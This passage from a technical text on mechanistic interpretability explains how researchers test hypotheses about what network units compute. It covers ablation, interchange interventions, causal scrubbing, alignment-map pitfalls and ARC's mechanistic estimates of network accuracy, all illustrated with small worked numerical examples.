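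A network can produce all the outputs of a state machine without passing through its states one at a time. Parity again gives a simple example. Treat each 1 as the instruction "swap" and each 0 as "keep". For the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, we can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs:

| Round | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Start | swap, keep, swap, swap, keep, swap, keep, keep |
| After 1 round | swap, keep, swap, keep |
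| After 2 rounds | swap, swap |
| After 3 rounds | keep |

The combined instruction is "keep", so the machine ends in Even, where it began. This took three rounds instead of eight steps, and we never worked out the state after, say, the fifth symbol. A sequence twice as long needs only one more round.

The same method works for any finite state machine, because each input symbol maps each state to a state, and neighbouring maps can always be combined. Liu and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to prove that a transformer can simulate any such machine on a sequence of length T with a number of layers proportional to log T. A step-by-step simulation would need about T steps.

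Some machines allow even shorter shortcuts. One example is a counter that moves up or down by 1 but stays between 0 and 3. Liu and colleagues showed that two attention layers are enough to simulate this kind of machine. The first adds up all the moves as if there were no limits. The second finds the last time the counter was at a limit and corrects the total from there. Starting from 0, the moves up, up, up, up, down give an unlimited total of 3. The counter was last at a limit after the fourth move, when it was at 3 and the unlimited total was 4. The total has since fallen by 1, so the correct answer is 2.

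So a transformer that gives the right state after every symbol may not be updating a stored state. Testing it on sequences longer than those it was trained on can provide some evidence, because a shortcut with a fixed number of layers may fail on them. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that transformers trained on parity generalise to somewhat longer sequences but not to arbitrary lengths. Another possible test is to replace activations in the middle of a sequence. In a recurrent network, the replacement affects all later outputs through the hidden state, but in a transformer that uses a shortcut, later positions may collect the original symbols again.

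Transformers trained on the same task may also use different shortcuts. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied language models that had learned to track the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in rounds, much as in the parity example. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement was equivalent to an even or an odd number of swaps, then combined rearrangements in a similar way to find the exact order. With five objects, the first step rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders.

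The models that relied on combination alone tended to learn faster and generalise better. Both kinds of model can answer correctly at the training lengths, so a researcher who extracted a state machine from those answers would get the same machine for both and miss the difference that affects performance on longer sequences.

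## Intervening to test whether the computation is used

A unit can follow its rule on every input and still have no effect on the output, so researchers also change activations during a run and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The simplest interventions show only that a unit affects the output. Others test whether it does so because of the rule, and the most demanding, causal scrubbing, tests a full explanation of how the network produces a behaviour.

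### Ablation

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The value can be zero, the unit's average activation, or its activation on another randomly chosen input (resampling).

The choice can change the result considerably. The counting network for Rule 150 computes

output = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

where s is the number of ones in the window. Suppose we ablate the unit ReLU(s), whose average over the eight windows is 1.5, and read any output of at least 0.5 as a 1.

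| Value given to the unit | Accuracy on the eight windows |
|---|---|
| Its real activation | 100% |
| Zero | 50% |
| Its average, 1.5 | 75% |
| Its activation on a random window | 69% on average |

When the unit is set to zero, the output is never positive, so the network always predicts 0. When it is set to 1.5, a value that no real window produces, the network happens to get six of the eight windows right.

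Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, argues for resampling. A researcher who says a unit doesn't matter usually means its activation contains no information relevant to the task. Later layers may still depend on the activation's usual size and spread. Resampling preserves these and breaks only the link with the current input, whereas zeroing the activation or replacing it with its average tests a slightly different network.

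If performance falls after resampling, the output depended on some information in the activation, but the test doesn't show which information. This is why Gray's ablations showed that both layers were necessary but not what they computed. If performance stays the same, either the network doesn't use the unit for this task or something else made up for the loss.

For a group of units, it also helps to ablate random groups of the same size, as Chang and Bergen did. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* develops formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts.

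### Replacing a unit's activation with the rule's prediction

A more specific test replaces the unit's activation with the value the rule predicts. For a "New York" unit, we would set the activation to its usual high value on "New York" and to 0 everywhere else. If the output stays the same, whatever the rule leaves out doesn't affect it. If the output gets worse, the network was using something the rule misses.

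This result means little without an ablation for comparison. Suppose a language model's loss is 3.00 normally, 3.10 when we resample the unit and 3.02 when we insert the rule's values. The rule's values then avoid 80% of the increase in loss caused by resampling. If resampling had raised the loss only to 3.001, almost any replacement would have kept it close to 3.00.

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to a two-layer transformer. Each input is a logical formula with ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x1", and up to five variables. The network has to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, and it is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

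Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer reads the clauses and that units in the second layer check the formula against particular assignments of its five variables, of which there are only 32. Of that layer's 512 units, 34 matter much, and high activation in any one of them is enough to make the network output "satisfiable".

They wrote two sets of rules for the 34 units. In the simpler set, a unit is active if at least one assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other set uses decision trees, in which an assignment can also make a unit less active.

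| Upper limit of the error rate (95% confidence) | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas on which the rules got at least one unit wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answers that changed when the rules' values replaced the activations | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| The same, without enlarging the inserted values | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists described the units worse but preserved the answers better. This can happen because the network's last step works roughly like a logical OR, so any set of rules that together cover all 32 assignments will give the right answer to every formula, even if it describes individual units badly. The replacement test is therefore good evidence about how the network uses the 34 units and weaker evidence about what each one computes. Palumbo and colleagues require an interpretation to both predict the activations and preserve the output.

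The size of the inserted values also mattered. The researchers counted a unit as active if its activation exceeded 0.5, but inserted a value of 2 for each active unit. Without this boost, up to a quarter of the answers changed. Researchers who run a replacement test should therefore report which values they inserted and whether those values are typical of the unit.

Predicting an activation does not by itself explain its role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that describes an activation in words, then checks the description by having a second model reconstruct the activation from it. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to recover the activation, but testing whether it correctly describes the activation's effect on the model requires an intervention.

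### Swapping activations between runs

An interchange intervention copies activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). The hypothesis predicts a specific new output, so a wrong hypothesis is less likely to pass by chance than in an ablation.

The running-maximum units in the AlgZoo network give a clear example if we assume that their weights are exactly 1, −1 and 0. Units 2 and 4 add up to the largest input so far. Unit 7 compares this maximum with the next input:

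h7 = ReLU(maximum − input)

In one run, the inputs 0.5 and −0.2 leave units 2 and 4 at 0.5 and 0, so the stored maximum is 0.5. In a second run, the inputs 1.3 and 0.1 leave them at 1.3 and 0, so the stored maximum is 1.3. We copy both activations from the second run into the first and continue the first run with the input 0.8. If the network uses these activations as a running maximum, unit 7 should be ReLU(1.3 − 0.8) = 0.5. Without the copy, it would be ReLU(0.5 − 0.8) = 0.

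Copying unit 2 alone would have given the same result, because unit 4 was at 0 in both runs. This test therefore can't show whether unit 2 stores the maximum by itself. Reversing the source inputs to 0.1 and 1.3 shows that it doesn't. The maximum is still 1.3, but it is now the latest input, so unit 2 holds only the earlier maximum, 0.1, and unit 4 holds the increase of 1.2.

| Copied from the source run | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Stored maximum | Unit 7 after the input 0.8 |
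|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unit 2 only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Unit 4 only | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Only copying both units gives the predicted 0.5. A single-unit hypothesis can therefore pass the test on some input pairs and fail it on others, so the test should include pairs for which rival hypotheses predict different results.

An interchange test can fail because the network does not use the variable, because the researcher copied the wrong units, or because the network holds another copy of the variable elsewhere. A pass shows that, for the pairs tested, the copied activations can change the output as the hypothesised variable would. The test does not cover parts of the algorithm that the interchange did not change.

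### Causal abstraction

These tests are based on causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory treats both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as sets of variables that affect one another, and an alignment map specifies which activations correspond to which algorithm variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding effects.

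In practice, researchers test a sample of interchanges. For each pair of base and source inputs, they run the algorithm on the base input with one variable set to its value on the source input. They then run the network on the base input with the matching activations set to their values on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two outputs match. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network does.

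A high score can be misleading if most interchanges should have no effect. In the running-maximum example, if the next input were 2.0, unit 7 would be 0 whether the stored maximum was 0.5 or 1.3. Suppose the algorithm predicts no change for 800 of 1,000 pairs. Units that the network never uses would still score 80%. Units that were right on those 800 pairs and also produced the right change in 150 of the other 200 would score 95%, although they failed a quarter of the informative tests. It makes sense to report the score on those 200 pairs separately.

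The alignment map can assign a variable to a coordinate computed from several units, instead of to whole units. We then re-express the activations in the new coordinates, swap one coordinate and convert the result back. For units 2 and 4, we could use their sum and their difference. In the run where they are at 0.5 and 0, setting the sum to 1.3 and keeping the difference at 0.5 changes them to 0.9 and 0.4. Unit 7 then gives the predicted 0.5, and we have changed only the maximum.

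Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that when alignments are chosen by hand, someone has to guess which ones to test, and a bad guess may miss an algorithm that the network does implement. Later methods, such as distributed alignment search, train the change of coordinates to maximise the score. This reduces the guesswork, but it also makes it easier for a wrong hypothesis to fit.

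### Testing written explanations of GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of about 300,000 units in the language model GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested some of these explanations by observing the units and intervening on them.

The observational test covered 300 units chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best explanations, according to GPT-4's own scoring. Only 64% of the words that fitted an explanation activated the unit, and only 50% of the unit's activations were on words that fitted. One unit that supposedly detected days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

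The original score was high because it came from only ten passages per unit, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. For example, a unit might activate only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating sentences from the explanation.

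The interventions use tasks that depend on the concept in an explanation, such as naming capitals, changing the tense of a verb and converting miles to kilometres. If a group of units represents years, for example, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001.

They intervened on groups of units, starting with those whose explanations matched the concept most confidently. On most tasks, these groups had no more effect than randomly chosen units. Units chosen by explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than units chosen because their activations correlated best with the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of units by that correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So units with much larger effects existed, but choosing units by their written explanations mostly missed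 them.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single unit was enough to steer the model in the predicted way. That may reflect how GPT-2 XL spreads information over many units, and not only the quality of the explanations. It also doesn't hold for every model and intervention, since Arora and colleagues changed Llama's answer to most of their questions about capitals by rescaling one unit. (Rescaling can push a unit further than copying a real activation would, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

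No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment. It used one old model and explanations written by a 2023 system, so it doesn't show how good newer explanations are. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that researchers still hadn't agreed on how to score them.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change one variable and leave the rest of the network alone, so they can't show that everything else is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing tests this too. The researcher hypothesizes which parts of the network carry out which steps of an algorithm, then replaces every activation that, under this hypothesis, can be replaced without harming performance.

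Consider a network that reads three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method can take

- A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3
- B's activation from (1, 9, 2), because 9 is also greater than 3
- C's activation from any input at all

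It makes all these replacements in the same run and then works backwards. For example, under the hypothesis A ignores the second and third numbers, so the paths that carry them into A get values from other random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before. If performance drops, the hypothesis omits information that the network uses or misdescribes what some part represents.

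An interchange intervention normally tests whether changing a variable produces a particular new output, while causal scrubbing tests whether performance is preserved when everything that shouldn't matter is changed.

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that determines whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. Its researchers had three claims about the network:

1. Three attention heads pass the important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equally many of each kind. The third checks that the nesting depth is never negative.
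2. The first two heads get their information from the position of the first bracket, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of opening brackets.
3. The third head depends on whether the depth is negative at each position, counting from right to left.

| Claims tested together | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

On this scale, 100% is the loss of the intact network and 0% is its loss with the correct answers shuffled. The score fell as the hypotheses became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements. A single run testing the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs.

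The 72% score makes the explanation seem more complete than it was. The loss was 0.0003 for the intact network, 4.30 with shuffled answers, and 1.22 under the full hypothesis. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed network did worse than this because it often gave high probability to the wrong answer, though its answers still contained useful information.

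The method can also miss a mistake if two features usually occur together. An early version of the first claim left out the check for an opening bracket at the start and still recovered 88%, compared with 93% after the check was added. Someone who saw only the 88% would have had little reason to suspect the omission.

In a second test, the researchers studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. A simple description of these heads recovered 35% of the performance. A revised description, in which the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with several other changes, recovered 86%.

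Even a very high score wouldn't prove that a hypothesis is complete. Some networks contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply, and a hypothesis that ignores those parts may score too high on inputs where the rule works. Drawing correlated activations from separate inputs can also make their errors cancel, which improves performance for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

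Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on the relevant variable. This works for brackets, but two random sequences of real numbers will almost never have exactly the same maximum, so testing the AlgZoo units would require a version that accepts approximate matches. The number of runs required can also grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

One author later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris wrote that no one has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy and that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Someone pointed out in reply that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test. These views are compatible and suggest that the method is most useful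 for small networks and for comparing hypotheses about the same behaviour.

### Activations outside their usual range

An intervention may give a unit an activation that it never has in ordinary use, and the network's response may then reveal little about how the network normally behaves. For example, if units 2 and 4 are at 1.3 and 0, and we lower their sum to 0.5 but keep their difference at 1.3, they become 0.9 and −0.4. Unit 7 still responds as if the maximum were 0.5, but no ReLU unit can produce an activation of −0.4.

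Copying whole activations from real runs avoids impossible values but can still create impossible combinations. After the inputs 0.5 and −0.2, unit 7 is at 0.7, the gap between the maximum and the latest input. If we raise the stored maximum to 1.3 by copying units 2 and 4 from another run, unit 7 stays at 0.7. In a real run with a maximum of 1.3 and a latest input of −0.2, unit 7 would be at 1.5. Unit 1 subtracts unit 7 at the next step, so unit 1's total will be 0.8 too high.

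Copying the entire hidden state would remove this inconsistency, but any recurrent network with the right outputs would pass that test, whichever units stored the maximum. A better compromise is to copy only the claimed units between runs that are otherwise similar, then check whether the resulting activations resemble those from ordinary runs. An effect that appears only when the activations don't resemble ordinary ones is weak evidence about normal behaviour.

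### Compensation after an ablation

Another part of the network may take over from an ablated unit. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that normally contributed much less began to copy the name. Measuring only the effect on the final answer would therefore have underestimated how much the ablated heads normally contribute.

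Resampling can reduce this problem. Suppose a main unit outputs +1 or −1, and a backup unit supplies the same signal only when the main unit is at 0. Setting the main unit to 0 switches on the backup, so the output doesn't change. Resampling instead sets the main unit to +1 or −1, which keeps the backup off and makes the output wrong half the time.

This won't work if the backup responds to wrong values as well as missing ones. In that case, the researcher can ablate both units together, or measure the main unit's direct contribution to the output while holding later layers at their original activations. Because a backup can hide the effect of an ablation, finding no effect doesn't show that a unit is unused. A large effect from resampling is fairly good evidence that the network relied on the unit.

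### Directions that combine an unused signal with a dormant one

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interchanges along a direction in activation space can succeed for the wrong reason. A small network shows how. Its input x is either +1 or −1, and it has three hidden activations:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

The real signal goes through h3. The output ignores h1, and h2 is dormant because it is 0 on every input.

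Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores x in the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally. When x = −1, the activations are (−1, 0, −1). Copying the component along this direction from a run with x = +1 adds 1 to both h1 and h2, which gives (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 − 1 = +1, as the hypothesis predicts. The reverse swap also gives the predicted output, so the score is 100%, even though the network never uses this direction to carry x.

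The intervention succeeded because h1 varies with x and h2 can affect the output. Linking them created a path that doesn't operate in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models, including on the task with Mary and John. They also showed a case in which earlier circuit analysis supported the chosen direction, and they didn't conclude that all such interventions are worthless.

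Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They showed that it also covered some intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attributed the practical examples to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. Their objection is reasonable when a direction is rejected just because part of it doesn't affect the output, because a real feature may be spread over several units, and later layers may not use all of those units.

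We can tell the difference, at least in the small network, by separating the direction into its parts. Copying h1 or h2 alone has no effect, in h2's case because it is always 0. Copying h3 alone changes the output as predicted. The misleading intervention also moves h2 to 1, outside its usual range. Copying each part alone and looking for values outside the usual range are both worth doing for a learned direction in a larger network, where the real path is harder to see.

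### Alignment maps that can fit almost anything

The freedom to choose an alignment map creates a more general problem. Take again the recurrent network in which one unit counts the 1s and the output step reports whether the count is odd. We can write any count as a pair consisting of its parity and half the count, rounded down:

4 = (even, 2) and 7 = (odd, 3)

If we copy only the parity from the second pair into the first, we get (odd, 2), which corresponds to a count of 5. The output changes from even to odd, as it would if the network stored parity. Every such interchange succeeds as long as the output step can handle the new count. But the map, rather than the network, extracted the parity by dividing the count by 2 and keeping the remainder.

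Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much stronger version of this result. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden activations, so a complex enough map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. Another is that each possible output has some hidden activations that produce it, so the map can turn the altered variables into activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

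Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task. On a simpler task of judging whether pairs of objects are equal, untrained networks scored over 80%.

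Requiring the map to be linear prevents this kind of universal match. But it also means assuming that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some features are stored nonlinearly. They call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

Some comparisons are useful even without such a principle. In their experiments, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the language model trained, so a researcher can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores, as with probes.

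The problem is smallest when the hypothesis names the units and their roles before the test. For example, if the hypothesis is that units 2 and 4 add up to the running maximum, there is no map to learn, so a flexible map can't explain a successful interchange.

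## Judging how much an explanation covers and whether it is the only one

The formulas a researcher derives for individual units can all be correct and still fail to explain why the network works. In the 432-weight AlgZoo network, the score for each position is a weighted sum of all 16 activations. Suppose that, on some input, the five units with known formulas favour the right position by 1.0. The network still answers correctly if the other eleven units shift the balance by −0.4, but not if they shift it by −1.4. To explain an accuracy of 95.3%, we need to know how often each case occurs, and we can't work that out from the five formulas.

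ARC analysed three networks from this family. All of them read a sequence of random numbers and find the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Units | Numbers read | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Formulas for 5 units, no adequate estimate of accuracy |

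### Two ways to grade an explanation

For ARC, explaining a network's performance means producing a mechanistic estimate of it, a figure deduced from the weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts the correct answers. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule also applies inside the network, so a mechanistic estimate can't use a correlation between two units measured on 100 sample inputs.

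A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, we could guess that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10% of the time without looking at any of its weights. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One way to judge an explanation is to compare the average squared error of a mechanistic estimate based on it with that of sampling, using the same amount of computation for both. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random sequences estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as those 10,000 runs should typically come at least that close to the true accuracy.

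This comparison needs more than one network, because a method that always answers "95.3%" would be exactly right for this one. ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random starts is better but takes more compute.

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts surprise in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 2^k carries k bits, so a coin flip carries 1 bit and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11. The measure counts the bits from each check of the weights that the explanation relies on and that could have come out differently. It also counts any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once we have the estimate. The guess of 10% adds no bits from checks but leaves a great deal of surprise, while an enormous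 list of checks might leave none but add far too many bits.

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. The idea is that training made the weights unusual, and a good explanation shouldn't need more coincidences than training introduced.

### The 10-weight network

With only two numbers to read, x and then y, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. After rescaling, the two units have input weights of +1 and −1. Once the network has read x, they hold

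A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(−x)

so A holds x if it is positive and B holds its size if it is negative. After y, they become

A′ = ReLU(y − pA + qB) and B′ = ReLU(−y + rA − sB)

where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is

D = vB′ − uA′

where u and v are positive. If D is positive, the network answers "second".

If x is positive, there are three cases:

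- If y is less than px, only B′ is active. D is positive and the network answers "second", which is right because y is smaller than x.
- If y is greater than rx, only A′ is active. D is negative and the network answers "first", which is also right.
- If y lies between px and rx, both units are active, and D = (up + vr)x − (u + v)y.

In the last case, the network is always right only if up + vr equals u + v. The trained weights satisfy this to within about 1 part in 2,048. Negative values of x give three more cases of the same kind, for six regions in total. In each region, D is a weighted difference of x and y.

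The error rate follows from geometry. In the last case, the network switches its answer along a line that is very close to the correct one, y = x. The slopes differ by about 1/2,048, so the angle between the lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The matching region for negative x has a similar gap, and the two together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs come from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the error rate is this angle divided by the full circle:

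(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The measured error rate is very close to the calculated value. The calculation takes only a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC counts the surprise as follows.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which of x and y has the larger coefficient in the four regions with one active unit | 4 |
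| Near equality of the coefficients in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the estimate is nearly exact. The third line of the derivation above follows from the second, so not counting it separately would lower the count to 36. Nobody measured the bits of optimisation, but ARC finds it plausible that they match the total, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal. Calling this "full understanding" therefore depends partly on judgement even here, although it is hard to see what else there is to explain about this network.

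The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand. Setting p, q, r and s to 1 removes the two difficult regions, and output weights of +1 and −1 then make D exactly 2(x − y).

### Why checking every region fails in deeper networks

ARC calls the analysis of the 10-weight network "brute force", since it checks every region separately. This can't work for much deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

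The 432-weight network applies a ReLU to 16 units at each of ten steps. Each of these 160 activations is either zero or positive, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, though most probably never occur. If a million did, and each needed one check worth 1 bit, the explanation would take a million bits. The weights contain only 13,824 bits if each is a 32-bit number, and training can't have put more bits of optimisation into them than that. The explanation would therefore be far too long to count as full understanding. A million checks would also have to improve on a million random samples, which would give the accuracy to within about 0.02 percentage points.

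The 32-weight network is deep enough that ARC rejects a pure brute-force explanation. Its researchers instead used approximate symmetries between parts of the network, which reduce both the computation and the number of surprising checks. They produced two estimates, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that they amount to a full understanding.

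For the 432-weight network, ARC expects that someone will have to combine this approach with formulas for the units and automate most of the work.

### Later attempts on the 432-weight network

Several readers have tried to explain the network since ARC published it. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the total each receives from the other units, before the new input arrives, is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The weighted sum explained 99.2% of the variance overall and about 95% on some subsets.

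For units 1, 6 and 7, this agrees with ARC's formulas, in which the weight should move from the largest number to the second-largest at a particular delay. The result for unit 8 was new. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour and had not studied ten of the other units.

Keane, another reader, looked at the whole network and found that setting every input to zero except the two largest raised the accuracy to 100%, which suggests that interference from the other eight inputs causes the mistakes. Almost every ablation did serious damage, so the eleven undescribed units can't just be spare capacity.

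In Keane's account, the network's hidden state moves along a spiral as it reads more numbers, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into scores for the ten positions. A smaller offset, about a quarter as large, distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. This way of storing a position is quite different from keeping a list of maxima.

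Keane then worked out which units are active at each step, given where the two largest numbers are. While the active units stay the same, every step is linear, so the steps combine into a single matrix. There is a different matrix for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variance in the scores. When it comes second, one direction accounts for 87–93%.

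This is real progress, but it is not yet a mechanistic estimate of the 95.3%. Someone in the discussion asked whether Keane could turn the argument into such an estimate, noting that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with the matrix analysis but wasn't sure that it did what was asked. The analysis also considers only the two largest numbers, whereas the interference that seems to cause the mistakes comes from the rest.

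### Estimates for random networks

ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes networks made of ordinary layers with random weights and estimates their average output over normally distributed inputs. The method approximates the probability distribution at each layer in turn, calculating averages, variances and some higher-order statistics, without running the network on any input.

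ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its estimation method sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method was often slower in practice because the researchers had not optimised the code for their hardware. Its advantage over sampling grows with width but breaks down as networks get deeper.

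The method relies on the weights being random. It first treats the activations as normally distributed, then tracks only the simplest departures from that. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the method would need some hint about which ones to track. ARC still describes good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". It is running a contest to improve the methods for networks with random weights, with submissions open until 17 October 2026 according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

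An explanation can also succeed on ARC's measures without helping a person understand the network. As ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains, it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because it is meant for an algorithm rather than a human reader. A researcher who wants to say what a unit computes needs an explanation that people can understand, but can still use ARC's measures to check how much the stated rules leave out.

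### Formal guarantees

A mechanistic estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a proof gives a guaranteed lower bound, though it may be too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs about transformers that find the largest of four numbers. They describe these proofs as a pessimistic form of ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of a network to the values that would do the most harm.

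An explanation is valuable here if it leads to a good guarantee for much less computation than running the network on every input.

For example, the 95.3% guarantee for these transformers (the match with the AlgZoo network's accuracy is a coincidence) relies on their having a single attention layer and no ReLU units. To show that a network is right on 5, 9, 30, 12, it is enough to check sequences that end in 12 and contain 30 and at most one of 5 and 9. This reduces the work from checking combinations of four numbers to combinations of three.

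Gross and colleagues also counted how many free numbers each proof leaves to be measured. The count was about a billion for the exhaustive check, about 16,000 for the 95.3% guarantee, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter proofs. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

However, the guarantee also depends on how well the proof bounds the errors. One way of splitting a sum into two parts before assuming the worst case for each raised the average guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that nobody has found a good way to bound the errors. Gross and colleagues suggest that arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case ones might help, which is close to what ARC is attempting.

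### Four axioms for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to the network's layers. They test it against four criteria, which they call axioms, and don't require a proof.

| | One step at a time | All the steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the network's activations | Given the network's own activations, does the step predict the next ones? | Starting from the input, do the steps predict the activations? |
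| Compare with the network's output | If the step replaces its layer, does the output stay the same? | If the steps replace all the layers so far, does the output stay the same? |

The answer has to be yes for all but a small fraction of inputs, which researchers can estimate from a sample.

The right-hand column matters because small errors add up. If an explanation has three steps and each is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole could be wrong on as many as 15%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and others' well-known 2023 analysis of modular addition included only the kind of evidence in the left-hand column. The two rows can also disagree. For the 2-SAT network, the rules that described the units less accurately preserved more of the answers.

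The axioms are easy to check and reveal gaps that a single score would miss, but whether an explanation satisfies them depends on how the researcher divides up the network. If we treat the whole network as one step, any program with the right outputs passes, whatever happens inside. Palumbo and colleagues regard the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they leave it to the researcher to judge whether the program is understandable.

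### Two readings of the same network

Passing all these tests doesn't make an explanation the only one. Here is a network that computes the XOR of two bits, x and y:

A = ReLU(x + y), B = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = A − 2B

| x | y | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We could say that A computes OR, B computes AND, and the network computes "OR but not AND". We could also say that A counts the ones and that B corrects the count when there are two.

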